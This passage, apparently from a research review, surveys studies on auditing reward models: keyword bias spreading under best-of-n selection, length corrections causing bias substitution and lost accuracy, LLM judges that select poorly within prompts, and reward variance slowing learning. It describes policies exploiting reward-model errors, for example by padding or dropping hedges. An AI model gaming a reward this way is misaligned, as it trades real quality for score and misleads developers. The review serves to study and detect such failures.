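The two results are compatible because the policy's responses with the keyword were also better in other ways. If the keyword lowers Skywork's scores by 4.5 points in both settings, the other differences between the responses must add about 35.6 points. Selecting by reward therefore increased the share of responses with the keyword, even though the keyword itself lowered every reward model's scores. An audit of the keyword alone would have measured this effect correctly but wrongly suggested that selection would make the keyword less common.

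The problem was that the policy produced no good responses without the keyword. The reward models were not at fault in choosing responses with it, since the alternatives were worse. Hahm and colleagues ran a further experiment with reward models trained on each policy's responses, varying the gap in quality between responses with and without the keyword. When responses with the keyword were only slightly better, selecting from sixteen responses raised their share from 11.0 to 33.2 per cent, but the share didn't rise when the quality was about equal.

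A reward model can learn such a bias from preference data. GPT-4.1, which labelled the policy's responses, preferred the version without the keyword in 79.4 per cent of controlled pairs. But only the chosen response contained the keyword in 41.2 per cent of the preference pairs it labelled, and only the rejected response did in 0.12 per cent. A reward model trained on those pairs preferred the keyword version in 76.9 per cent of controlled pairs. Testing the labeller for a bias is therefore not enough to show that a reward model trained on its labels will be free of it.

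Hahm and colleagues deliberately linked the keyword to quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. The quality gap was also extreme, because the responses without the keyword came from a model trained to give bad advice. Links in practice seem likely to be weaker, but we don't know how strong they are.

### How correcting one bias can increase another

The covariance formula also explains why a repair can have side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study corrections that subtract a feature's estimated contribution from the reward. They call a feature spurious if it gives no further information about the true reward once we know the prompt and the response's other listed features. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed. For example, if quality consists of useful facts, length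 is spurious when the list includes the number of useful facts. If the list leaves that number out, length may not be spurious, because it helps to predict the number.

Suppose a reward gives a weight of 0.5 to length and 0.2 to a confident tone, both measured in standard deviations. If the features are normally distributed, the covariance formula is exact, and we can compute how far confidence rises, in standard deviations, when λ is 0.5:

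| Correlation of length and confidence in the policy's responses | Change in confidence, original reward | Change in confidence, length weight removed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | +0.4 |
| +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |

The first policy's longer responses were less confident, so rewarding length had reduced its confidence. Removing the length bias makes this policy more confident than it would otherwise have become, and the second policy less confident. The reward and the correction are the same in both cases, so we could not predict the direction of the change from any audit of the reward model on a fixed set of responses.

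Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting policies for which one correction has four different outcomes:

- Quality improves and no other spurious feature changes.
- Quality improves, but another spurious feature also changes.
- Quality does not improve, and another spurious feature changes (bias substitution).
- Quality falls without such a change (overcorrection).

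The audit results are identical in all four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the audit. We can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the policies trained with and without the correction, provided we can measure both quality and the other features.

They also tested a length correction in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on rewards from a Skywork model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. These are the averages without a penalty and with the largest one:

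| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Response length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Someone who measured only length and MMLU accuracy would have missed it.

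It is less certain that the policy became more confident because the reward model favours confidence. At the largest penalty, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points, so the policy gains by dropping it even if tone doesn't affect the reward model's score. Shorter responses may also leave less room to work out an answer. Links between features also don't always lead to substitution. The length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy in the training experiment, even though, in a separate sample of 14,375 responses to people who described their own bad behaviour, the responses that endorsed it were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

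Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve reported better results after training or selection but not changes in the other spurious features. They also repeated one published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of these the correlation was further from zero than before.

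### Good overall scores, poor choices

A correlation computed over responses to all prompts can also make a judge look better at selection than it is. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and compared its scores with reference scores released with the data. The correlation was 0.47, which many developers would accept. But picking the response that GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21.0 per cent of the possible gain over a random choice, and found the best response 31.6 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

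Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones, and GPT-5 could often tell these prompts apart. Differences between prompts account for 74 per cent of the variance in its scores and 81 per cent of the variance in the reference scores. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. This within-prompt correlation contributes 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06, to the overall correlation of 0.47, but best-of-n selection depends only on comparisons within a prompt.

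Ties also made selection worse, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores in about two thirds of comparisons. Landesberg therefore had GPT-5 compare responses directly on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8 to 3.9 per cent, and the share of the possible gain rose from 21.1 to 61.2 per cent. Some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which made the choice easier, but Landesberg used the same pairs for both methods. The low selection results were therefore partly due to how GPT-5 was asked to judge the responses.

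Held-out accuracy avoids differences between prompts because it compares responses to the same prompt. But it ignores the size of the margin, which can matter a lot in reinforcement learning. Replacing φ with the reward itself in the covariance formula gives a predicted rise in reward of Var(r)/λ. So a reward model whose scores barely vary across a policy's responses gives that policy little to learn from, even if it ranks them perfectly.

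Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times longer. They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using ArmoRM's scores as a stand-in for true quality. One reward model ranked every pair as ArmoRM did, but the researchers had compressed its scores to a variance of 0.111. Another had a variance of 0.630 and correctly ranked only 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own outputs. The less accurate model improved the policy faster in the early stages of training.

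The scores must also vary in the right direction, so high variance alone is not enough. Across the reward models in this experiment, variance alone had a correlation of 0.83 with the true improvement after one epoch, while variance combined with accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Training for too long on an inaccurate reward also let the policy exploit the reward's errors. The variance depends on the policy, so different language models did best with different reward models.

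How much low variance matters depends on the method. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is ideal for it even if the scores are close together. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which should undo a uniform compression of them. The experiment used RLOO, which doesn't include that step.

### What an audit can foresee

A feature audit can warn developers about an exploit before any policy has found it. If adding triple spaces raises the reward without improving the response, a policy that starts to write triple spaces will probably write more of them. The audit can't predict when this will happen, because a policy that never writes them can't learn that they pay. Other failures depend on the policy as well as the reward model, so we need at least a sample of its responses:

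| Possible failure | Simplest test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The policy learns to add a feature that the reward model overrates | Edits that add the feature, with a judgement of quality |
| An unwanted feature spreads because it accompanies better responses | Rewards for the policy's own responses, with and without the feature |
| The policy learns slowly because its rewards hardly vary | The spread of rewards among its responses to one prompt |
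| Best-of-n selection picks poor responses | Independent quality labels for the n responses |
| Correcting one bias increases another | Best-of-n selection or a short training run, with and without the correction |
| The policy discovers a new kind of response that the reward model overrates | A longer training run, with people reading the high-scoring responses |

The middle tests take little compute because they need only samples from the policy, and the covariance formula can use those samples to forecast the effects of mild optimisation. The forecast becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the covariances change. Held-out accuracy can also help predict results after training, as the PPE study found, but it doesn't show which features will spread.

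For a trial of optimisation, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction on at least two starting policies and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The quality labels should come from a source other than the reward model. Even then, the trial can rule out substitution only among the features the developers measure.
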